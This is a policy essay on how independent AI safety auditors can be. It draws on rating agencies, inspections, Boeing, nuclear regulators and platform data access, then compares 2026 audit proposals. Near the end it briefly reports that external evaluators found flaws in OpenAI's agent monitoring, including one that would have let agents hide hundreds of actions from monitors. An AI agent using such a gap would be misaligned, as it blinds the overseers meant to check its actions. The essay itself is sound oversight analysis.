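Under the national rules, an auditor's access also depends on who orders the audit. An auditor sent by the government may enter the premises, take samples and see relevant documents, which the owner must provide. The rules don't explicitly give the same right to an auditor commissioned by the owner. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine auditors' credibility.

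### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Bond ratings provide a cleaner test of the effect of payment. A rating agency grades how likely a company is to repay the money it borrows by issuing bonds. American agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. For several years, then, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid Standard & Poor's.

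In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared Standard & Poor's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

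Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to pay larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality. Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse, since the agency might have been too harsh before, or companies might have shared more information with an agency they were paying. But it's hard to see why better information would have helped only those issuers.

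A later study of credit ratings suggests the same. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

An AI auditor paid by developers might therefore become more lenient without any developer asking it to. We can't estimate the size of this effect from the bond study, since a rating is a forecast on a fixed scale and an AI audit may be a long report on a new subject. The study also didn't test a mixed arrangement in which an independent body chooses the auditor and the developer pays a fee it can't negotiate.

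### Shopping for a lenient inspector

Letting the inspected party choose its inspector can bias inspections even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose drivers can choose which garage in town tests their cars' emissions. A garage that fails more cars than its competitors will lose customers to them unless it relaxes its standards.

In studies of real car inspections, drivers who could choose an inspector favoured lenient ones and often didn't return to a station that failed their car, according to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of what other industries can teach AI auditors. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that broke emissions limits.

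Familiarity with a company may also affect an inspector's judgment. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. The evidence is mixed on whether making companies change auditors regularly helps, because a new auditor knows less about the company. A financial auditor may need a long time to understand a client's books, and an AI auditor may need as long to understand a training system.

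Commercial ties do not always make reports worse. Raji and her colleagues cite a study of independent experts' reports on company takeovers, which found that opportunities to sell other services did not affect the reports' quality. The risk from such ties depends on the job and on how easily someone else can check the result.

### When is an outside audit really a self-audit?

The same review compares 13 audit systems, covering subjects from nursing homes to organic food. Ten of them are third-party audits, and in six of those ten the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. Public officials carry out the audits in the other four.

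All six systems that let the audited party choose its auditor require the auditor to have some form of accreditation. Lawmakers who leave the choice to the company therefore usually try to limit it to qualified auditors. The FRONTIER Act would similarly limit developers to licensed verifiers.

All 13 systems also give auditors some way to see confidential information, such as site visits, interviews, or patient records. Outside auditors of AI have had much more trouble getting access. Raji and her colleagues consider this the most serious weakness of AI auditing. They don't accept trade secrets as a sufficient reason to refuse access, because the other industries have secrets too. Companies in those industries often choose and pay their auditors, but few can stop them from seeing the records.

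They also argue that some third-party audits may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company's audit of itself, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and little has to happen afterwards. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, but Gujarat's old system gives it some support. The auditors there were separate firms with their own certificates, yet the Board learned little from their reports that the factories didn't want it to know.

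HireVue, which sells AI software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an outside audit, controlled its scope and handled public communication about the results. The auditor reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and didn't independently test its data or models.

By this standard, the audits that Illinois will require are more than self-audits. Developers will hire the auditors, but the law guarantees some access and requires publication. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty could come closer to a self-audit, depending on the final terms.

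### Breast implants and the limits of a certifier's duties

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. EU law required it to have a certificate from a private "notified body", which a manufacturer could choose and pay. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always after giving notice. It checked the company's quality system but never examined the business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder later admitted ordering his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. French health officials discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after an unusual number of implants had ruptured.

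A patient sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records. The body had to use its powers fully only if it had evidence that a product might break the rules. But an inspector who doesn't look at purchase records is unlikely to find evidence that a company is buying the wrong silicone.

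Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew of the fraud or overlooked it to keep a client, and TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. An inspector paid by the government could also have missed the silicone if it had announced its visits and read only the documents PIP prepared. The fee PIP paid may still have mattered indirectly, since a certifier known for surprise visits might attract fewer clients.

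The EU has since required unannounced visits at least once every five years. This should help because a certifier can no longer gain customers by promising not to make such visits. A similar rule for AI audits would reduce the pressure on auditors to accept whatever access a developer prefers.

### When Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than the EU and lets manufacturers' own employees do some of its work. At Boeing, selected engineers approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing still pays them. They know the aircraft well and can talk to its designers, so they have better access than almost any outside auditor.

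Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how the FAA came to approve the aircraft, and it published its final report in 2020.

The committee described several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA failed to give the agency important safety information. Some had raised their concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. The committee concluded that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest.

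The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's structure also didn't ensure that its employees acting for the FAA were independent enough. The FAA had delegated so much of the work that it had trouble judging what it still needed to check itself.

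These findings don't show that government engineers would have prevented the crashes. The House committee also reported that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. A regulator can become too close to a company without receiving money from it, especially when the company is a major national exporter.

Congress kept the system of delegation, but a law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The law also forbids Boeing and other manufacturers to interfere with those employees' work. Boeing still pays the ones who work for it, so the reform mainly addresses how they are selected and the pressure they face at work.

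### The case for delegation

Regulators delegate partly because they have little choice. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the certification work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The Gujarat Board, which is responsible for about 20,000 plants, had a similar problem. The state's High Court created the private audits in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing.

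Simply adding inspections may not help much. In another experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to double the inspection rate at some plants. The Board's own staff made the extra visits, but they had to visit plants at random instead of choosing which ones to inspect. The plants complied only slightly more than before.

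The extra inspections seem to have gone to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose for themselves, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model of the Board's behaviour, the researchers estimated that inspections targeted by the Board reduced pollution by three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the Board had poor information about the plants' pollution.

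This supports giving discretion to people who know where to look. An AI regulator with no technical staff might waste a large budget auditing harmless models, while a developer's safety team could point to the risky ones immediately. But the inspectors who used their discretion well in Gujarat worked for the regulator, and the study gives no reason to think the factories would have chosen equally well which plants to inspect.

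The 2018 result is consistent with the success of random assignment in the earlier experiment because the two studies randomized different things. The audit experiment randomized which auditor went to a factory that had to be audited anyway, so the factory couldn't pick a lenient one. The inspection experiment randomized which plants received extra visits, so inspectors couldn't use what they knew about the plants to target those visits. A regulator could assign auditors at random and still send them first to the developers that worry it most.

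Backchecks have to be random so that the auditor can't predict where they will happen, which means they can't be targeted at the worst developers. A regulator that can afford only a few extra inspections therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about missing those developers or about trusting dishonest auditors.

### Payment, selection and access

Only some of this evidence concerns access. The table sorts the main cases by what differed between good and bad outcomes, or by what went wrong.

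| Case | Payment | Selection | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Changed, along with the checks on auditors | Changed at the same time | Much the same in both groups |
| Bond ratings | Changed from investors to issuers | Possibly affected, since a paying issuer can take its business elsewhere | Possibly affected, if issuers shared more with an agency they paid |
| Car inspections | Drivers are the customers | Drivers prefer lenient stations | The inspector has the car |
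| PIP implants | PIP paid; effect unknown | PIP chose; effect unknown | Announced visits, with no check of records or products |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing paid the FAA's representatives | Boeing employees did the FAA's work | Good for the representatives, but the FAA didn't get all they knew |

The bond study gives the best evidence on payment alone, and the car inspections on selection. The Gujarat experiment gives more convincing evidence of cause and effect than either, but it can't separate the effect of payment from that of selection. In all three, the inspector usually had access to what it had to judge. A Gujarat auditor could put a probe in the chimney whether the factory or the pool was paying. Factories in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, so the experiment couldn't show what surprise audits would have added.

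The evidence on access is thinner. Raji and her colleagues cite an analysis of inspections in which the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations. The analyst blamed this partly on managers screening the information and interviews beforehand. Raji and her colleagues also cite a study of nursing homes in which unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, although announced ones could be better for finding organisational problems. Both findings support limiting a developer's control over what an auditor sees and when, but we can't tell from them how much this would improve an AI audit.

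Raji and her colleagues suggest that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent, and they leave the question to later research. The Boeing case is consistent with this, because the FAA's representatives had excellent access but worked for Boeing, the company they were checking. The PIP case shows the opposite risk, that a company could mislead even an independent auditor who saw only the documents it had prepared.

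## What happens when outsiders work inside the organisation that holds the evidence?

Government inspectors work inside American nuclear power plants every day. A plant's owner can't choose them, bargain over their pay or keep them out, so the inspectors' record is useful evidence of what access achieves when the inspected party has little control over it. Social media companies are close to the reverse case, because they have kept control of the data while letting academics they didn't pay study their platforms since 2018.

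### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, employs the resident inspectors, usually at least two at each site. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, so plants pay for their own inspections. But because the fees are compulsory and go to the agency, a plant can't pay a lenient inspector more or replace a strict one.

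The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on access, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a plant to give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them, according to the text published by FindLaw. Inspectors who show identification and follow the plant's controls on security, radiation and personal safety must be given "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff at a power reactor may not tell others that an inspector is on site unless the inspector asks them to.

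The ban on announcements helps because some misconduct is easy to stop while an inspector is present. A maintenance crew that skips a safety check could start doing it as soon as a colleague radioed that an inspector was coming. By contrast, factories in Gujarat and the French implant maker PIP knew the dates of their audits in advance.

A resident inspector can walk around the plant, watch people work, sit in on meetings and read the daily fault reports without asking. She has to ask for older records and for explanations from staff. The plant can make her follow the same safety procedures as its employees, but it has to let her inspect any records, premises and activities that her job requires.

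Altman's promise of "employee-like access" resembles the wording of the NRC's rule, and the NRC's experience suggests that such a phrase needs interpretation even when it is law. The NRC had reworded its draft, on commenters' advice, to stress that inspectors would have the same access as employees. In 1979 an inspector questioned the entry procedures at Point Beach, a plant in Wisconsin, and the owner took the matter up with the agency. The NRC held that, with some exceptions, plants had to give inspectors immediate access without an escort. A few months later one of its lawyers was advising on inspectors' access to plants that required a training course first. The regulator could settle these small disputes, whereas OpenAI decides for itself what "employee-like" means.

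The NRC has also long limited inspectors' time at any one plant, usually to seven years. Like changing a company's auditors, moving inspectors guards against too much familiarity but loses some knowledge of the plant.

### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water. The acid had been leaking for years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant throughout.

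The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion. NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and rust, but didn't recognise their importance or fully pass them on. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

Better access would probably have made little difference to the Davis-Besse inspectors, who had seen some of the evidence and misjudged it. In the earlier worked example, the auditor has some chance of missing a fault even when the developer withholds nothing, and Davis-Besse suggests that this chance can be substantial when nobody expects that kind of fault. An AI auditor working inside a developer could likewise read a strange log entry and not investigate it.

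The owner had also misled the NRC. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that employees had given the agency false information about the reactor lid, and it paid $28 million under an agreement to avoid prosecution. Permanent access therefore didn't stop people at the plant from lying about what they had checked, but it let the government compare their statements with the plant's records afterwards.

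Rotating resident inspectors does not relieve pressure on their managers, and the clearest official criticism of the NRC for being too close to the industry concerned those managers. In 2001 the agency wanted plants with similar designs to check their reactor lids by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. The NRC's chairman disputed the finding.

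Davis-Besse shows that even with a strong right of access, oversight depends on inspectors who understand what they are looking at and managers who act on their reports. But we can't infer from this one failure how often resident inspectors succeed. When an inspector notices a faulty valve and the plant repairs it, there is no accident to count.

### Social Science One and the missing data

In 2018 two American academics, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, set up Social Science One to help researchers study Facebook's effect on democracy. Facebook was then dealing with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of users through an academic's app. The company needed to look open, but the scandal also gave it good reason to be nervous about giving data to academics.

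The founders tried to make the research independent by taking two of the five powers away from Facebook. Foundations paid for the research, and the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit, awarded the grants. Outside reviewers chose the projects without Facebook's input, according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019). Facebook still prepared the data and decided when to release it.

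The 83 chosen scholars expected a large dataset of the web links people shared on Facebook. By August 2019 they had received "only a portion of what they were told they could expect", the funders complained in The Express Tribune's *Researchers studying Facebook's impact on democracy threaten to quit*. Teams studying elections in Italy and Germany were still waiting, BuzzFeed News reported, and Facebook had withdrawn its offer of some data on privacy grounds. Advisers to Social Science One called the reduced dataset that arrived "extremely limited in scientific value".

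The scholars could see only what Facebook had prepared for them. They had to request everything else through the intermediary, and Facebook could refuse or respond slowly.

On 27 August the funders gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the full dataset, or they would recommend ending the project. In *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019), Nelson promised to pay the existing grants in full whatever happened. That was fair to scholars who had planned their work around the data. But the grants had always gone to the scholars, so Facebook had little to lose financially if the funders left. The UN had little leverage in Syria for a similar reason.

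Facebook missed the deadline, the foundations left, and the parties gave different accounts of why. In a statement from Social Science One, the group and Facebook thanked the foundations for their help over a "planned one year term". The Hewlett Foundation, one of the funders, blamed technical and legal complications. Another funder, John Arnold, wrote that "little could be learned" from the data, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* (2019).

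These accounts fit what each party had at stake. Arnold could be blunt because he was leaving. Social Science One had reason to describe the funders' exit politely, because it would lose its purpose if it stopped working with Facebook. But in December it complained, in its *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019), that Facebook still hadn't provided anything close to adequate access. An intermediary that depends on a company's cooperation can still criticise it, but Social Science One could apply little other pressure.

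Facebook released a much fuller dataset in February 2020, almost two years after the project began. It added random noise to the figures so that nobody could work out what a particular person had done. Some of the delay was therefore spent solving a real privacy problem, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have used the same problem as an excuse. The scholars had no way to tell how much of the delay was necessary.

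In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left about half of its American users out of the dataset, those whose political leanings it couldn't identify. Researchers had by then spent over a year working with the data.

Suppose half of users are politically engaged, and 20% of the links they see are about politics, compared with 4% for everyone else. If both groups see the same number of links, the average across all users is 12%. A researcher with data only on the engaged group would report 20% and could not discover the mistake from that dataset, however carefully they analysed it.

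Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy found the discrepancy by comparing the dataset with a report that Facebook had published about its most viewed content. Both sets of figures came from Facebook, so he could make this limited backcheck only because the company had published other figures that didn't match the dataset. Facebook described the omission as a technical error and apologised. There is no evidence that it was deliberate, and a company trying to look good would be unlikely to publish the report that exposed it.

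### "Independence by permission" in the 2020 election studies

Facebook (now Meta) cooperated more closely with outside academics for the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who recruited most of their team from Social Science One, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The academics worked with Meta's researchers on experiments that changed what users saw. Meta funded the studies but didn't pay them.

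This gave the academics a say in the research design, which the earlier grantees had lacked. Andrew Guess, lead author of two of the papers, helped to decide which data to collect, which questions to ask and how to design the experiments, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023). An outsider who helps to plan the measurements isn't limited to data the company has already collected.

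Meta and the academics also let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, watch their work and report on it publicly. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he described the academics' position as "independence by permission" and didn't think others should copy the project, as he explained in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. These judgements are compatible because his criticism concerned who could decide what it was possible to study, rather than the quality of the papers.

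His main objection was that Meta held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. As in the earlier project, the academics had to request data instead of searching for it themselves, and Meta could refuse.

Wagner also noticed that Meta influenced the order of the papers. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports that Meta's researchers expected changes to users' feeds to have little effect and pushed to finish those experiments first. Wagner thought one could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring. Meta's researchers may have had ordinary scientific reasons, but the example shows how a company can affect what the public learns without changing the text of any paper.

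The first four papers appeared in July 2023, two years later than planned. One found that removing reshared posts from people's feeds didn't reduce polarisation and left them knowing less about politics. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. Some of the academics disagreed with that reading, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. They could say so because they controlled their own conclusions, but Meta had a much larger press office to publicise its interpretation.

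In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), published when the papers came out, Meta described the partnership more favourably than Wagner did. It said the academics had been fully independent throughout and didn't answer to Meta. The academics also said they had had the final word on the papers' conclusions, and Wagner found that Meta had mostly kept its promises. But Wagner wasn't the only critic. According to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), people who took part in the project also warned against repeating its model.

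One of the four papers compared Facebook's usual ranking of posts with a chronological feed and concluded that the ranking was not a major source of misinformation. In 2024, researchers led by a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, while the experiment was running. The usual ranking may therefore have looked better in the study than it would have in an ordinary month.

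This criticism matters whether or not Meta intended to influence the result. A developer that tightened its safety filters halfway through an audit would create the same difficulty, whatever its reasons. An auditor needs a dated record of changes to the system, and a right to receive it without first having to suspect that something changed.

### When a regulator orders the access

The EU tried to remove the need for permission with Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Before the Act, researchers depended on platforms' voluntary schemes, which limited what they could study (Coimisiún na Meán, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, handles most requests because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

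Article 40 covers platforms and search engines that more than 45 million people in the EU use each month. A researcher who wants data that isn't public goes through five steps:

1. She applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in her own country or directly to the one where the platform is based. Her own regulator can give only a preliminary opinion.
2. The regulator where the platform is based checks seven conditions. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, and be able to keep the data safe. She must also need the data, use it to study risks to the EU as a whole or the measures against them, and promise to publish her results free of charge.
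3. If she meets the conditions, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the deadline and how the platform must provide access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. It can also ask for mediation, but the regulator still makes the decision.
5. She gets access, and the regulator can end it if she stops meeting the conditions.

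A platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), commercial concerns are a reason to change how the researcher gets the data, for example by using a more secure system, but not an automatic reason to refuse. This is close to the earlier conclusion that the risk of leaks justifies security measures but not a veto. A platform that thinks the researcher has no right to any data can still appeal under Irish law, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson.

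The regulation also addresses some complaints from Facebook's earlier projects. Platforms must supply documentation for the data, including change logs, and can't restrict which analytical tools researchers use. Researchers can request the results of tests on new features, which Wagner's colleagues could get only with Meta's agreement.

Researchers still have to know what to ask for. Without asking, they can see only a catalogue in which each platform lists some of its data. The regulation lets them request data that isn't listed, but they have to guess that it exists. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute, described the catalogues as superficial in September 2026. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that the law never defines "data", and argues that platforms take advantage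 of this by interpreting the word as ready-made sets of anonymous statistics. Under that interpretation, a researcher might get a table of deleted posts but not the emails in which managers discussed what to delete.

### No approvals in almost eleven months

Applications opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Weller reported that regulators hadn't approved any.

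Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the first day they could for TikTok's data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator rejected their application in February, after about 80 working days. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that they failed five of the seven conditions. They failed to prove that they worked at universities because their documents weren't in English or Irish.

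The applicants mostly blamed themselves. They had written the application like a request for a research grant, when the regulator needed a legal case strong enough to survive a challenge in court. They thought a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officers should help from the beginning. This advice is sensible but favours rich universities, and a small research group might never apply.

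A regulator also has reason to be stricter than a grant committee. The public would blame it if a researcher it had approved leaked millions of people's private messages, but would be unlikely to notice if it rejected a good application and the study never happened. The Irish regulator can therefore be too cautious even if it is honest and independent of the platforms. It also has limited staff, and other countries can't take over much of the work because so many platforms are based in Ireland.

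Up to September, regulators hadn't approved any application that a platform would have had to answer, so the low number of approvals isn't evidence that platforms have blocked access. We don't yet know how often platforms will ask for changes or go to court. The delay also looks less unusual when compared with the voluntary schemes, since Facebook took almost two years to release its main dataset to Social Science One's scholars.

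Under the same article, the platforms themselves decide which researchers qualify for access to public data. Researchers who used this route in its first year met inconsistent forms, stalling and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that at X, formerly Twitter, no applicant in a group tracked by researchers got direct access. The company rejected some and sent others repeated sets of questions. The tracker relies on researchers who chose to share their correspondence, so it may overrepresent people with complaints, but it is still striking that none succeeded.

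Applicants to X and to the Irish regulator have so far received much the same amount of data, but in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve, which includes free access and faster decisions. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, so the fine may not have solved the problem. But when scholars were waiting for Facebook's data in 2019, nobody could fine the company for the delay. Researchers who think a regulator is too slow also have a weaker remedy than those obstructed by X, because nobody fines the regulator.

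In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, as Peers records in *Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act's extra duties begin four months after a company joins the list, so researchers should be able to request data about ChatGPT from around the end of 2026. They might request data on how often it gave voters false information, or the results of OpenAI's tests of a new feature.

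Article 40 wouldn't suit most safety audits. It is for studying a service's risks to the EU, so it probably doesn't cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The wait of 80 working days, about as long as Apollo's entire pilot at OpenAI, is also too long for a check before release. And a vetted researcher would receive only the data she asked for, so she could miss something she hadn't thought to request but would have noticed in a corridor if she had an NRC inspector's access.

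## Which powers should the developer keep, and for which kind of audit?

A developer can give up some of the five powers over an audit and keep others. For example, it could let an outside body choose the auditor but still decide which computers the auditor uses. In 2026 several groups proposed ways to divide these powers, and none of the proposals would leave all five with the developer or take all five away.

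### What the proposals would change

On 18 September, days after Amodei and Altman made their pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set five conditions for frontier developers:

1. Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
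2. Each developer hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the board. The developer may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time.
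4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding is secure even if they reach some.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They can also talk to staff one to one.

The last condition makes "employee-like access" more precise by specifying the type of employee. A junior engineer may see only one project, but a senior risk assessor needs to see most of them.

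The first condition would probably rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic, because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. But the letter lets the developer choose the auditor, so a company could meet all five conditions and still pick the qualified organisations it expected to be most lenient.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, quotes the company's hope that assessors will "challenge our assumptions" and find risks it has missed. This is a more ambitious role than the one in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which defined outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them.

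According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI wants outsiders to assess its safety arguments, its safeguards and its models' dangerous abilities, and to investigate critical incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. Access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual property limits. The developer would get time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

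Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the purpose of an audit, which is to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Moving the five powers wouldn't solve the last problem, because the company could still ignore the report of an auditor who held all five.

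*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes the strictest independence rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and they want a cooling-off period for staff moving in either direction between developers and auditors. The table compares their terms with those of the Forum and OpenAI.

| Power | AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI's principles, as Constantin and Punto Informatico describe them | Brundage and colleagues |
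|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | Developer, from independent organisations | Several competent and independent assessors, divided by expertise | Standard terms to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor |
| Paying | No pay that depends on findings; secure funding | Independence expected, but no particular source of money | Disclosure of financial ties; urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer |
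| Setting the scope | Systems, serious incidents and company practices | Agreed in advance | The whole company; the auditor can adjust the scope as issues emerge |
| Opening the systems | Everything a senior risk assessor can see, with exceptions | Proportionate to the agreed task | Proportionate to the scope and the level of assurance |
| Approving publication | Auditor, after limited redaction | Developer gets time to fix problems and can request redactions | Developer can correct factual errors; a redacted version for the public |

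The Forum and OpenAI differ most over access. Under the Forum's terms, auditors can see everything relevant unless the developer can justify an exception, including records that nobody thought to mention. Under OpenAI's terms, they can't see such a record until someone adds it to the agreed scope.

### Who pays the auditor, and who picks it?

The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would stop an auditor's income from depending on any one developer. Each large developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund and decide which assessors qualify. The fund would choose and pay the assessor for each job, and assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

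In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie estimated that 0.05% would be $10 million to $50 million for a top company. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate-assurance audit at about $1 million or more, so even $10 million could probably pay for several. But a developer can threaten to leave a voluntary fund when it dislikes a report, which is a harder problem than raising enough money. A compulsory levy, like the fees nuclear plants pay their regulator, would remove that threat.

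The fund's managers could also be too close to the industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That would help the fund start quickly but give the Forum early influence over who counts as qualified. Government funding avoids this problem but exposes auditors to government priorities, which may change after an election.

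Someone other than the developer can assign the auditor, even if the developer pays a fixed fee. A regulator or fund would keep a list of qualified auditors, remove those with conflicts of interest and pick one of the rest at random. The developer could object to the auditor picked if it gave a reason, but it couldn't suggest a replacement. This prevents the developer from choosing a lenient auditor. Random assignment was part of the reforms that cut false reports by about 80% in Gujarat.

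AI has far fewer auditors to choose from. Suppose six organisations can test what a model knows about biology, and four of them already do business with the developer. Choosing at random between the other two offers little protection, because the developer can get to know both. Cooling-off periods would leave even fewer eligible auditors. One compromise would be to apply the strictest rules to the people who write the conclusions and let specialists with disclosed ties to the developer advise them.

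### Telling readers what the auditor could not do

There is already a standard form for disclosing the conditions of an evaluation, AEF-1, which Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early to adopt. It includes questions about those conditions and about the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, published such a disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and in the end got four days. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

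The disclosure lets readers give the result less weight than they might have if they had known only that a specialist non-profit had tested Astra. But disclosing afterwards that a test was short doesn't give the auditor more time, and readers may stop paying attention if every report says that time was short. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template on which auditors also explain their assumptions, limitations and reasons for choosing their approach. A fixed template lets readers see when an auditor has left part of it blank.

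A contract can stop an auditor from disclosing its conditions. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

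OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. They told readers about this restriction and said they expected more transparency in future.

### How long should a redaction last?

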